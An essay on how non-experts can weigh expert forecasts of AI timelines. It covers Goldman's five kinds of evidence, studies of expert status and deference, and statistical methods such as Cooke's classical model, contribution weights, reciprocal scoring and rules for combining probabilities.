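Very few of the people reporters quote on AI have a list of forecasts that was fixed in advance and scored. Readers have to decide whom to trust from other signs, such as job titles, reputation and how convincing a person sounds. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) examines how people can make this choice when they know too little about a subject to judge the answers themselves. He considers five kinds of evidence: rival experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and past record.

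### Arguments

A layperson can rarely check an AI researcher's argument directly. The argument may depend on a claim about how a training method behaves with ten times the computing power, and a layperson can't tell whether the claim is true or how strongly it supports the predicted date. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a critique of the approach Goldman began, agrees with him that novices have very poor prospects of settling such questions themselves.

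Goldman suggests watching how experts debate each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more, even if the listener can't follow the details. A reader can try this on a written exchange between two AI researchers by noting which objections got no reply. Quick, smooth answers are weaker evidence of knowledge, because people can learn to give them, and frequent interviews provide plenty of practice.

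Even a long debate may not show who is right. After the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance of an extinction-level disaster from AI by 2100. The worried group put it at about 25% and the sceptics at about 0.1%. After the participants had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, their estimates had hardly moved closer together, though Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, thinks they largely understood each other's arguments by then. They also said how various events before 2030 would change their estimates, and the most useful of these would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the gap. The dispute was about danger rather than dates, but a reader who spends an evening on the arguments about dates is unlikely to get much further.

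### Agreement from other experts

Goldman warns against simply counting the experts on each side. Suppose expert X makes a claim and expert Y agrees. Y's agreement is further evidence for the claim only if

P(Y agrees | X makes the claim, and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X makes the claim, and it is false)

If expert Y repeats 80% of expert X's claims whether or not they are true, Y's agreement adds no evidence for them. If Y repeats 80% of X's true claims but only 40% of the false ones, Y's agreement doubles the odds that a claim is true (a likelihood ratio of 2).

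When one expert agrees with another, a layperson can look for signs that the second reached the view independently, for instance by building a separate forecasting model, or checked the first's reasoning and has rejected some of the first's other claims. Without such signs, a large group may deserve less weight than a small one whose members are more reliable and more independent. Goldman says creationists wouldn't become more believable than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

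In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One possible weakness is that Goldman's calculation treats X's reliability as known. If it isn't, and Y is a capable engineer who chose to follow X after working with several other researchers, that choice is some evidence that X is reliable. But this is evidence about X, and it is weaker if Y's colleagues follow X only because Y does.

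Expert disagreement can be reason enough to act, even when we can't tell who is right. 80,000 Hours compares AGI to an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode. Hardly anyone would board it, even if the other 70% disagreed. The comparison holds only if the 30% have some ability to predict the outcome, which is harder to establish for AGI than for aeroplanes.

### Credentials and reputation

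Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts, since established experts award them to people who have mastered a field's methods and accepted facts. A researcher's doctorate, publications and prizes are easy to look up and are good evidence that the researcher understands machine learning, but they don't show that the researcher can predict when AI will reach a milestone.

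Reputation can be a poor guide even on questions within an expert's own field. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Expert Status and Performance* with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. Participants briefly described their training and experience, then privately rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to do. A person's status was the average rating from the others. Everyone then answered five to ten factual questions from their own field, based on sources they were unlikely to have seen, such as unpublished results. They answered again after a discussion.

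Workshop participants agreed closely about who the best experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and the ratings others gave them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 across workshops. It was high even where most participants hadn't met before and had heard each person speak for only about a minute. Participants with more years of experience got higher ratings in every workshop.

The ratings were much less useful for predicting who would be accurate. In the table below, a negative correlation means people with higher status made smaller errors.

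| Workshop | People | Status and error, before discussion | Status and error, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, but five of the six correlations after discussion are negative. Their average is about −0.2, so status may explain around 4% of the differences in accuracy. With so few people and questions in each workshop, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship, though its results make a strong one unlikely. Burgman and colleagues' conclusion that testing people is the only way to find the accurate ones is therefore a little too strong.

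Burgman and colleagues also found that the group's average answer was usually at least as accurate as its highest-status member's. But they compared the group's average after discussion with that member's answer before discussion. This favours the group, because discussion improved average accuracy in every workshop.

All the participants were specialists, so the study doesn't show whether specialists are more accurate than laypeople. It does suggest that a panel of AI researchers could agree on who the leading experts are, yet those experts might not be much more accurate than the rest. The test was easier than forecasting AGI, because the questions had known answers and covered subjects the participants had trained in.

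### Interests and past record

A financial interest is often the easiest sign for a layperson to check. Goldman cites a review of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. To check an AI researcher's financial interests, a layperson can look up their employer, shares and funders.

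Checking experts' interests helps when only one of two experts has an interest in the answer. It helps much less when a whole field shares one. Goldman thinks a novice will struggle to detect a shared interest, and gives the example of a research community that habitually exaggerates its evidence to attract funding. AI companies, university laboratories and groups that study AI risk can all raise money more easily if powerful AI seems close. Their agreement that it is close may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks, even though they compete and often disagree about what to do.

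Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence of the five, because a novice can often check a prediction after the event. Only an astronomer can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Similarly, someone who can't judge whether an AI system will win a mathematics medal next summer can read the result in the autumn.

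A record is more convincing if guessing was unlikely to produce it. A doctor who picks the right drug from thousands gives stronger evidence of skill than a commentator who answers one yes-or-no question correctly. If 100 commentators each guess the answers to five yes-or-no questions, with even odds on each, about three will get all five right, and journalists will probably choose those three to interview.

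Goldman also suggests that proven experts can vouch for others, such as people they have trained. Since nobody has a proven record of predicting when AGI will arrive, this works only for nearer milestones such as benchmark scores.

### Whether anyone is an expert on AI timelines

Karnofsky (2021) argued in *AI Timelines* that nobody's job or qualifications made them an expert on when transformative AI (AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future) would arrive. He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, which funded work on AI risk. The question involves machine learning, neuroscience, economic history and probability, and no academic field covered all of them. He also doubted that forecasting of this kind suited an academic field. Political scientists, for example, study how elections work, which is a different activity from forecasting who will win one.

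Karnofsky agreed that the discussion was small and insular but thought it was a mistake to wait until hundreds of specialists had criticised each other's work and reached a consensus. That could take decades, and an idea that nobody takes seriously attracts few critics who could find its flaws. Anyone who always waits for a consensus will also never be among the first to notice something important. These are reasons to act on uncertain estimates, but they don't make the estimates more accurate.

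Open Philanthropy asked outside specialists to review most of the reports behind Karnofsky's estimates. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an independent check, judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports, and that his probabilities were reasonable in light of them. This is reassuring about the individual reports, but most of the reviewers were assessing one report in their own subject, so their approval doesn't extend to the final dates.

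Several organisations now work on AI timelines, including the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute, and their staff have thought about the subject for much longer than most AI researchers. Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, experts have an unusually large number of true beliefs about the main questions in their field. In the weaker sense, they only need to know the evidence and what others make of it. Specialists in AI timelines are experts in the weaker sense, but nobody can yet show that they are experts in the strong one. They are a good source of evidence and arguments, but their knowledge is a less certain reason to adopt their dates.

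#### AI researchers

Researchers know what current systems can do, which methods have failed and which problems remain. Someone without this knowledge may mistake a solved problem for an obstacle.

Karnofsky replied that building a technology and forecasting it are separate activities. He compared relying only on AI researchers to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, since each group has only part of the relevant knowledge. Larrick and Feiler report a more general finding in *Expertise in Decision Making*: people who perform exceptionally well in one field show little of that advantage in others. For example, a chess master is no better than anyone else at detecting fraud.

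In 2021 the choice of experts made little difference to Karnofsky's estimate. He gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He read AI researchers' survey answers as implying 20%, 50% and 70% by the same years.

#### Laboratory staff

Staff at AI laboratories see unreleased systems and the results of failed experiments. 80,000 Hours says the leaders of AI companies have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. It guesses that AGI will take longer than they expect, perhaps by only a few years.

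AI company staff may see new systems early, but this helps less with distant milestones, and confidentiality rules may prevent them from describing what they have seen. A reader can ask whether an employee has worked on the ability being forecast, since a salesperson may know little more about the next model than a journalist does.

#### Superforecasters

Superforecasters have demonstrated forecasting skill, which the other groups mostly lack. They have practised putting numbers on uncertain events and correcting their mistakes, and few have careers that depend on AI. But their record is on short-range world events, and Larrick and Feiler's finding also casts doubt on whether it carries over to AI, unless forecasting is a skill that applies to any subject.

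In the XPT, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 1%, while the experts put it at 6%. Karger suggests that the superforecasters may know too little about the subject, or that the experts may be biased towards seeing high risks. He adds that both groups might be wrong. Readers can't tell from the gap alone which explanation is right, so picking one already means deciding whom to trust.

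A forecaster with a detailed picture of how AGI might work could notice things that general forecasters miss, and some people would prefer one such forecaster to any number of general ones. But the picture can be wrong, and its detail tends to make the forecaster more confident.

### Whose opinions people borrow

People who talk about AI timelines often get their dates from someone else. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few had formed their own view. He worried that people were treating each other's opinions as independent when they might all come from the same ten or so people.

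Clarke and a co-author then asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites with a lot of discussion of AI risk, to rank the three people they deferred to most on timelines. The 91 people who answered in October 2022 most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Each of these two answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below these four.

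Even these few people weren't fully independent. Clarke and his co-author put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster because they considered the trio's views highly correlated. Cotra had written a report estimating the cost of training an AI model as large as a human brain, and Karnofsky used it as one of the main sources for his own dates.

The survey can't show how many opinions trace back to these people, because anyone could answer and the respondents were probably not typical even of the two sites. It's also hard to distinguish deference from an independent view. Some respondents may have named themselves because admitting to a borrowed opinion is embarrassing. Others may have been persuaded by an expert's technical argument and counted the conclusion as their own. As a commenter on Clarke's post pointed out, they might have heard only the arguments on one side.

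Another commenter recalled more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI would soon reach a certain level of ability. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter questioned a couple of them further and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI reached that level about a year later. The dozen or more people may mostly have been repeating Hassabis's opinion, but it was well informed, so tracing the rumour to its source was more useful than dismissing it.

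Clarke recommends that people say whose view they are reporting and how they arrived at it. A listener learns much more from "I defer to Cotra" than from "median 2040", because they can then check whether their own estimate already includes Cotra's opinion.

### Yudkowsky's remembered predictions

If someone has no scored record, a reader can look up what they have predicted. Garfinkel (2022) did this for Eliezer Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky helped found the institute that became MIRI and did as much as anyone to develop and spread the idea that AI could destroy humanity. By 2022 he was publicly saying that it almost certainly would. Garfinkel argued that people should take his arguments seriously but shouldn't defer to his probabilities more than to those of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

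He gave two clear examples of failed predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

A third example, the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, is less clear-cut. Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement writing an AI that would improve its own code and rapidly become far more powerful, without needing much computing power. He thought it at least plausible that economic output could then grow by 20 orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson gave more importance to computing power and data. Progress since then has fitted Hanson's view better, because the leading systems have needed enormous amounts of both.

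Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. He hadn't fully read some of the material, and thought there was about a 50% chance he would later want to correct something.

Critics said that predictions from Yudkowsky's youth were no more relevant than a bad school essay. Garfinkel answered that few young people start an organisation and spend years of their careers on such a prediction. He also thought Yudkowsky's old forecast of extinction from nanotechnology closely resembled his current one about AI.

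The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made the stronger objection that counting misses favours people who stay quiet or repeat the average view, and penalises those who produce new ideas. Most people without a mixed record, he said, have never made a bold claim that could fail. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. He thought Yudkowsky had an excellent record of finding such ideas, and cited as evidence that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade.

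Garfinkel replied that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are different skills. The first person to take an idea seriously may have seen the evidence early or may simply have been too confident. This seems right for anyone who wants a date or a probability. Clarke's survey also shows that some members of the community were deferring to Yudkowsky, so the community's change of view is weaker evidence than Ngo suggests.

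Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't properly weighed the failed predictions against Yudkowsky's long experience, and so hadn't supported his conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky. He also wished he had explained that he noticed the examples while reading old papers and mailing lists. His list is a good reason to doubt Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but it can't show that other researchers are equally reliable, because he didn't search their old writing similarly. A fair comparison would cover the same years for each person and include every dated prediction, successful or not.

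### Trusting people who already agree with you

Scientists often judge a colleague's reliability by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own. This is reasonable if experiments have already tested those opinions. Goldman's novices can't do this because they don't trust any opinion of their own on the subject. Most people who read about AI have a hunch about timelines, and that hunch can influence which experts they consider sensible.

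An expert's agreement with the reader is slight evidence that the expert is reliable, if the reader's own view is worth something. Suppose a reader is 70% sure that a milestone will arrive by 2040, and thinks an unfamiliar forecaster is equally likely to be skilled (right 90% of the time) or guessing (right half the time). If she predicts arrival by 2040, the chance that she is skilled rises from 50% to 57%. If she predicts the opposite, it falls to 40%. Both changes depend on the reader's own 70%. If the reader rates her as more reliable because she agrees, and then gives her prediction more weight as a separate opinion, they count their own view twice.

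The effect is larger when a reader chooses a whole group this way. Suppose half of a group of 20 experts expect AGI before 2035. A reader who agrees with them finds eight of those ten thoughtful, but only three of the ten who expect it later. Of the 11 experts the reader now trusts, 73% expect AGI before 2035, compared with 50% of the full group. The reader may still believe they chose the experts for the quality of their reasoning.

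Groups can do the same. A commenter on Clarke's post described "anti-deference", in which people worried about AI dismiss experts who contradict them, such as Gary Marcus. If Marcus says current methods can't produce AGI, they may even become more confident that it is near. The commenter thought the group ignores whole fields with something to contribute, including cognitive science and the history of technology, because few people in those fields belong to it.

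Deciding who counts as an expert before reading anyone's forecast can reduce this bias. Burgman and colleagues recommend a formal and transparent process for choosing panels, although they didn't test whether it makes panels more accurate. For an AI milestone, a reader could specify a panel of five machine-learning researchers who have published on the relevant ability, five economists who study automation and five forecasters with at least 50 scored questions. Someone else could then pick the names and collect the forecasts. The reader would exclude people only for reasons written down beforehand, such as having forecast a different milestone.

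A reader who already knows what each group tends to say can still choose criteria that give the answer they want. For example, requiring experience at a leading AI company will probably produce early dates. It helps to draw up the criteria with someone who expects a very different date, and to settle them before either person looks at the forecasts. If the two can't agree on criteria, each can use their own, and they can report both results.

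## Calculating weights and combining forecasts

Once a panel has answered enough questions with known answers, an analyst can calculate each member's weight instead of guessing it from titles and reputation. Cooke's classical model weights people by how well they judge their own uncertainty. Contribution weights are based on how much worse the group would do without each member. A simpler method averages only the forecasts of a few top scorers. The analyst then needs a rule for combining the weighted forecasts.

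### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke developed his method in the late 1980s, and researchers have since used it to study nuclear safety, food poisoning, volcanoes and melting ice sheets. Experts answer the target questions, which are the ones the analyst cares about, and a set of seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst then takes five steps:

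1. Count how many of the true answers to the seed questions fell into each of the expert's four intervals.
2. Work out the calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have got counts at least this far from the expected ones by chance.
3. Work out the information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
4. Multiply the two scores.
5. Give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff, and divide the weight among the others in proportion to their products.

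To get the calibration score, the analyst first calculates 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of true answers in an interval and *p* is the expected share. The analyst then looks the result up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score for a question is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), where *r* is the fraction of the plausible range that an interval covers.

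Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions about percentages. To keep the example simple, each expert's 90% range is the same for every question, with a median of 50. With a cutoff of 0.05, they get these weights:

| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | 90% range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 30–70 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 56% |
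| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 40–60 | 0.31 | 1.15 | 0.36 | 44% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 45–55 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

C gives the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fall outside them. Calibration scores often differ by a factor of hundreds while information scores differ by a factor of two or three, so calibration largely determines who gets any weight. The cutoff makes little difference here, because C would have received only 0.4% of the weight without it.

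Analysts usually choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. This can give one expert nearly all the weight. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reanalysed a study of political violence in which all 15 experts had calibration scores below 0.001. One expert still got 98% of the weight because the others scored even worse.

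Experts are usually poorly calibrated. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that about three quarters of the 530 experts in studies since 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. When every expert scores very badly, an analyst can make the calibration test less strict to spread the weight more widely, but Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, think equal weights are much better in such cases.

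Calibration scores can also differ for trivial reasons. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give identical answers to ten questions, except that four of one expert's medians equal the true values. That expert made the better guesses but scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83, because the method counts a true value that equals the median as falling below it. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between scores that are both above about 0.05, but the weights still use the exact scores.

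### Performance weights against equal weights

Testing weights on the same questions that produced them would make them look too good. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the weights using 80% of a study's seed questions and tested them on the other 20%. They repeated this for every possible split, such as the 45 splits in a study with ten questions. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of calibration and information in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, including those 33, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do at least this well by chance about twice in ten million tries.

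The gain came from narrower forecasts, with a small loss of calibration. Performance weights had an average calibration score of 0.43 on the held-back questions, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. The loss is small because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Performance weights work best when a panel has an outstanding member. They roughly doubled the combined score when the best expert had a calibration score above 0.5, but otherwise improved it by only about 20%.

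The weights matter less for a single best guess. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as their most refined performance weights did, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights. Equal weights therefore gave errors only about 13% larger than performance weights (1.65 ÷ 1.46), so most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges. Even that 13% probably overstates the advantage of performance weights, because this comparison didn't hold any questions back.

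Earlier tests gave mixed results. The decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time and found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later used the same approach in two analyses, only one of which found a significant advantage for performance weights. Colson and Cooke argue that leaving out one question biases the test against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight, which gives tails a 50% chance. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head favours the second expert by the same margin, so performance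 weights look worse than equal weights on every toss.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ only by luck. In each of 49 studies, they shuffled the panel's answers to each question at random to create imaginary experts with no consistent skill, and repeated this 1,000 times. If the real experts had differed only by chance, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels' scores in two or three studies. It did so in 20, so the differences are mostly real. They conclude that equal weights can't be as good as performance weights, but this doesn't follow, because experts can differ in skill even if ten questions are too few to measure the difference well.

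Calleo's simulations suggest that the cutoff is part of the problem. He created panels of eight experts, some of them badly calibrated, and tested their combined forecasts on new questions. Performance weights without a cutoff reduced the error by 13–19% compared with equal weights. With the cutoff chosen in the usual way, one or two experts got almost all the weight, and the results ranged from 6% better than equal weights to 1% worse. The experts were simulated, but the result suggests that an analyst should keep several people in the pool.

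Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, criticised weighting experts by performance. Cooke (2015) replied in the same journal that they had ignored a large public dataset on expert performance. Cooke and his collaborators produced much of the evidence for performance weighting, although the data are open and others have analysed them. In economic forecasting, equal weights have a stronger reputation. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), which examines surveys of expected inflation, uses equal weighting as its benchmark because it is hard to beat in practice. Hanea and Nane suggest that both views can be right, since equal weights often estimate a central value well, while performance weights are better for estimating the uncertainty around it.

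### Contribution weights and select groups

David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed a different measure in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (2015). The analyst scores the group's average forecast on resolved questions, then removes one person and scores the average again. That person's contribution is how much worse the group scores without them. The analyst drops everyone whose contribution is zero or negative and weights the others in proportion to their contributions.

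Suppose three people forecast two events, and both happen:

| Forecaster | Event 1 | Event 2 | Own Brier score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 0.13 | −0.004 |
| B | 90% | 50% | 0.13 | −0.004 |
| C | 50% | 90% | 0.13 | +0.036 |

All three forecasters are equally accurate, but C was confident about the event that the others were unsure of. The whole group has a Brier score of 0.094, which rises to 0.130 without C and falls to 0.090 without A. Contribution weights are therefore higher for people whose errors differ from everyone else's, a difference that a ranking by accuracy would not capture.

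The rule can also make a group's forecast worse by dropping people who give the same forecasts. In the example, A and B each look dispensable because the other is there, so the rule drops both. C alone scores 0.13, which is worse than the original group. This matters less in a large crowd. Budescu and Chen tested the method on 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events, and it did better than both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy. A second test, on economists surveyed by the European Central Bank, gave similar results.

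In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick recommend the simpler method of ranking people by a sign of ability, such as their accuracy on recent questions, and taking the unweighted average of the top five people's forecasts. In simulations and 90 existing datasets, this worked well under a wide range of conditions. Following the single best person and averaging the whole crowd each did badly under some of them.

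A group of five captures much of the benefit of averaging because experts tend to make the same errors. At an error correlation of 0.5, for example, five equally good experts are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a group of any size is worth at most two. The method also doesn't depend on measuring small differences in skill, since the top five all count equally. For an AI panel with only 15 or 20 resolved questions, it is probably safer than either of the other methods.

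### Seed questions for AI

Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by subject and by whether the answer already exists. They prefer predictions in the same subject as the target question. Facts from a neighbouring subject are a last resort, and the other two types are acceptable. For AI, the four types might look like this:

| Subject | Nobody knows the answer yet | The answer exists but is unpublished |
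|---|---|---|
| AI capability | The best score on a named benchmark at the end of next quarter | A laboratory's result on a test it has kept private |
| Neighbouring subject | The share of firms that report using AI in the next official survey | The electricity that a particular data centre used last year |

Unpublished results are quick to score but hard to use fairly, because an employee of the laboratory may already know the answer. The question then measures access instead of judgement. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions for a panel, but Hanea and Nane think there should usually be at least 15.

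Hanea and Nane also argue that seed questions should have the same form as the target questions, because skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. So if the target question is the date of AGI, the answers to the seed questions should also be dates.

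Asking experts for dates biases the scoring towards those who expect milestones early. Suppose that in January 2027 a panel predicts when 20 AI milestones will arrive, and the analyst scores the answers at the end of 2028. Only the milestones that have arrived by then have a true date to compare with, and these are the ones that came early. The analyst can avoid this bias by asking for the probability that each milestone will arrive by the end of 2028. All 20 answers can then be scored, and experts get credit for expecting delays as well as arrivals.

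The outcomes of AI seed questions also tend to share a cause. If one new model turns out much better than expected, it will raise scores on many benchmarks at once, so 20 questions about those scores will be more like a few questions about the model. In two studies of political violence and one of oil and growth, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 related seed questions held as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In his model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can hold more information than about 15 independent ones.

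When the answers to several questions depend on a shared cause, a well-calibrated expert can score badly, because one surprise can push most of the true answers outside the expert's ranges. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of the perfectly calibrated experts failed on the standard calibration score, when only 5% should have. A panel forecasting AI milestones should therefore get questions about a mix of capability, cost, adoption and computing power, with outcomes in several years.

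It is not known whether skill on such questions carries over to milestones decades away. Colson and Cooke point out that even where the classical model is well established, researchers rarely learn the answers to the target questions. The cross-validation studies show that people who do well on some seed questions do well on others from the same set, but researchers have to assume that this skill extends to the target questions.

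The assumption is weakest for distant AI milestones. A forecaster can predict next year's benchmark scores quite well by extending a trend. Forecasting AGI in 2045 requires a judgement about whether the trend will continue for decades, and no question that resolves in 2028 can test that. It seems reasonable to rely heavily on measured weights for milestones expected within a year or two, and to move most of the way back towards equal weights for milestones decades away. How quickly the weights should move towards equality as the forecast horizon lengthens is a matter of judgement.

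### Questions that won't resolve in time

Reciprocal scoring can reward people for forecasts that nobody can check for decades. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock describe it in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast, with higher rewards for closer predictions. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and reason well, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the most reasonable answer oneself.

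To test this, Karger and colleagues ran a tournament with questions that did resolve. People rewarded for predicting the other group's forecasts were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the events. This is encouraging, but the questions were about the near future, where forecasters have plenty of evidence to guide them to the same answer. The XPT also used the method for questions about distant dates.

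Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that everyone shares. If both groups believe that AGI is 40 years away and it arrives in ten, everyone still gets a high score. It can also discourage people from using private knowledge. Suppose a forecaster has good private reasons to give a milestone a 60% chance, but expects the other group to say 20%. If the penalty is the squared gap between her answer and the other group's, she would expect a penalty of 0.16 for answering honestly and none for answering 20%. Organisers can ask for her own forecast separately, but they then can't reward her for it.

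Using reciprocal scores as weights would therefore favour people who understand the consensus. That may be useful for filtering out careless answers, but it gives little reason to trust the consensus itself. The organisers also have to decide whose forecasts the participants should predict, which brings back the original problem of choosing experts. (LEAP's scenario question also concerned other people's answers, but the panel would have seen the outcome before voting.)

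### Rules for combining probabilities

The most common rule is the linear average, which multiplies each person's probability by their weight and adds up the results. Another rule averages the log odds:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = Σ *w* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

where *p* is a person's probability, *w* is their weight and *P* is the combined probability. This is the same as taking a geometric mean of the odds. The median is the middle forecast, or with unequal weights, the one at which the running total of the weights passes one half.

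Suppose three people give a milestone a 60%, 20% and 5% chance of arriving by 2035. The table shows the combined forecast with equal weights, with a weight of 0.6 for the first person and 0.2 for each of the others, and with weights halfway between these:

| Weights | Linear average | Average of log odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 28% | 21% | 20% |
| Halfway | 35% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 41% | 35% | 60% |

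Here the choice of weights matters more than the choice of average. Moving from equal weights to the unequal ones raises either average by about 13 points, while switching between the two averages changes the result by six or seven. The median doesn't change until the first person has more than half of the weight, and then it jumps to their forecast.

The rules differ most in how they treat extreme forecasts. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% and 10%, and 0.1% and 10%. The linear average is about 5% for both pairs, although the lower forecast is ten times smaller in the second. The average of log odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the person who said 0.1% had good reasons for going so low, but if they were overconfident, it gives their mistake too much influence.

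Averaging log odds fails when someone answers 0% or 100%. A single answer of 0% makes the combined probability 0%, unless someone else answers 100%, in which case the result is undefined. Many respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave such answers. An analyst can raise very low forecasts to a chosen minimum and lower very high ones to a chosen maximum, but the result depends heavily on those limits. Adamczewski found that the linear average of the survey's forecasts was roughly what averaging log odds would give if every forecast below 10% were raised to 10% and every one above 90% were lowered to 90%. He considers this an extreme adjustment, particularly since the survey asked for dates at those two probabilities.

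#### Extremizing

Extremizing moves a combined forecast further from 50%, usually by multiplying its log odds by a number greater than one. With a factor of 1.5, the 21% in the example becomes 12%, and 79% would become 88%. Jonathan Baron and colleagues give two justifications in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors tend to pull a linear average towards 50%. People also keep their forecasts closer to 50% because they know their own information is incomplete, but the group has more information than any of its members.

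The second reason applies only if people know different things. If all three forecasters have read the same papers, extremizing would make the result overconfident. Analysts usually choose the extremizing factor by finding what would have worked on resolved questions, and there are none for AGI. On a whole curve of dates, extremizing lowers the probabilities before the median and raises those after it, which narrows the range of dates. A narrower range is hard to justify when experts have so little feedback on the question.

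#### Averaging dates

Averaging experts' dates instead of their probabilities can produce a forecast that none of the experts believes. Suppose one person's 90% range for a milestone is 2027 to 2029 and another's is 2045 to 2055. Averaging the endpoints gives 2036 to 2042, which lies outside both ranges. Averaging their probabilities for each year gives a wide forecast with two peaks, which shows their disagreement. Colson and Cooke found that averaging experts' percentiles gave a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies from their cross-validation.

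The mean of a set of forecast dates is also very sensitive to large numbers. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 how long it would take for HLMI to become 90% likely, the median answer was 50 years, but a few people gave enormous figures, which raised the mean to about 457,000 years, according to Adamczewski.

### The mean and median in the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts combines its respondents' curves by taking the mean of their probabilities for each year. Adamczewski tried the median instead. For every milestone he compared, the median gave lower probabilities than the mean for early years and higher ones for late years, so the combined forecast covered a narrower range of dates.

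Suppose seven out of ten researchers give full automation of labour a 2% chance by 2060, and the other three give it 70%. The mean is 22% and the median is 2%. In a second group of ten, seven give it a 99% chance by 2500 and three give it 40%, so the mean is 81% and the median is 99%. In both groups the median matches the majority's forecast, while the mean allows for some chance that the minority is right.

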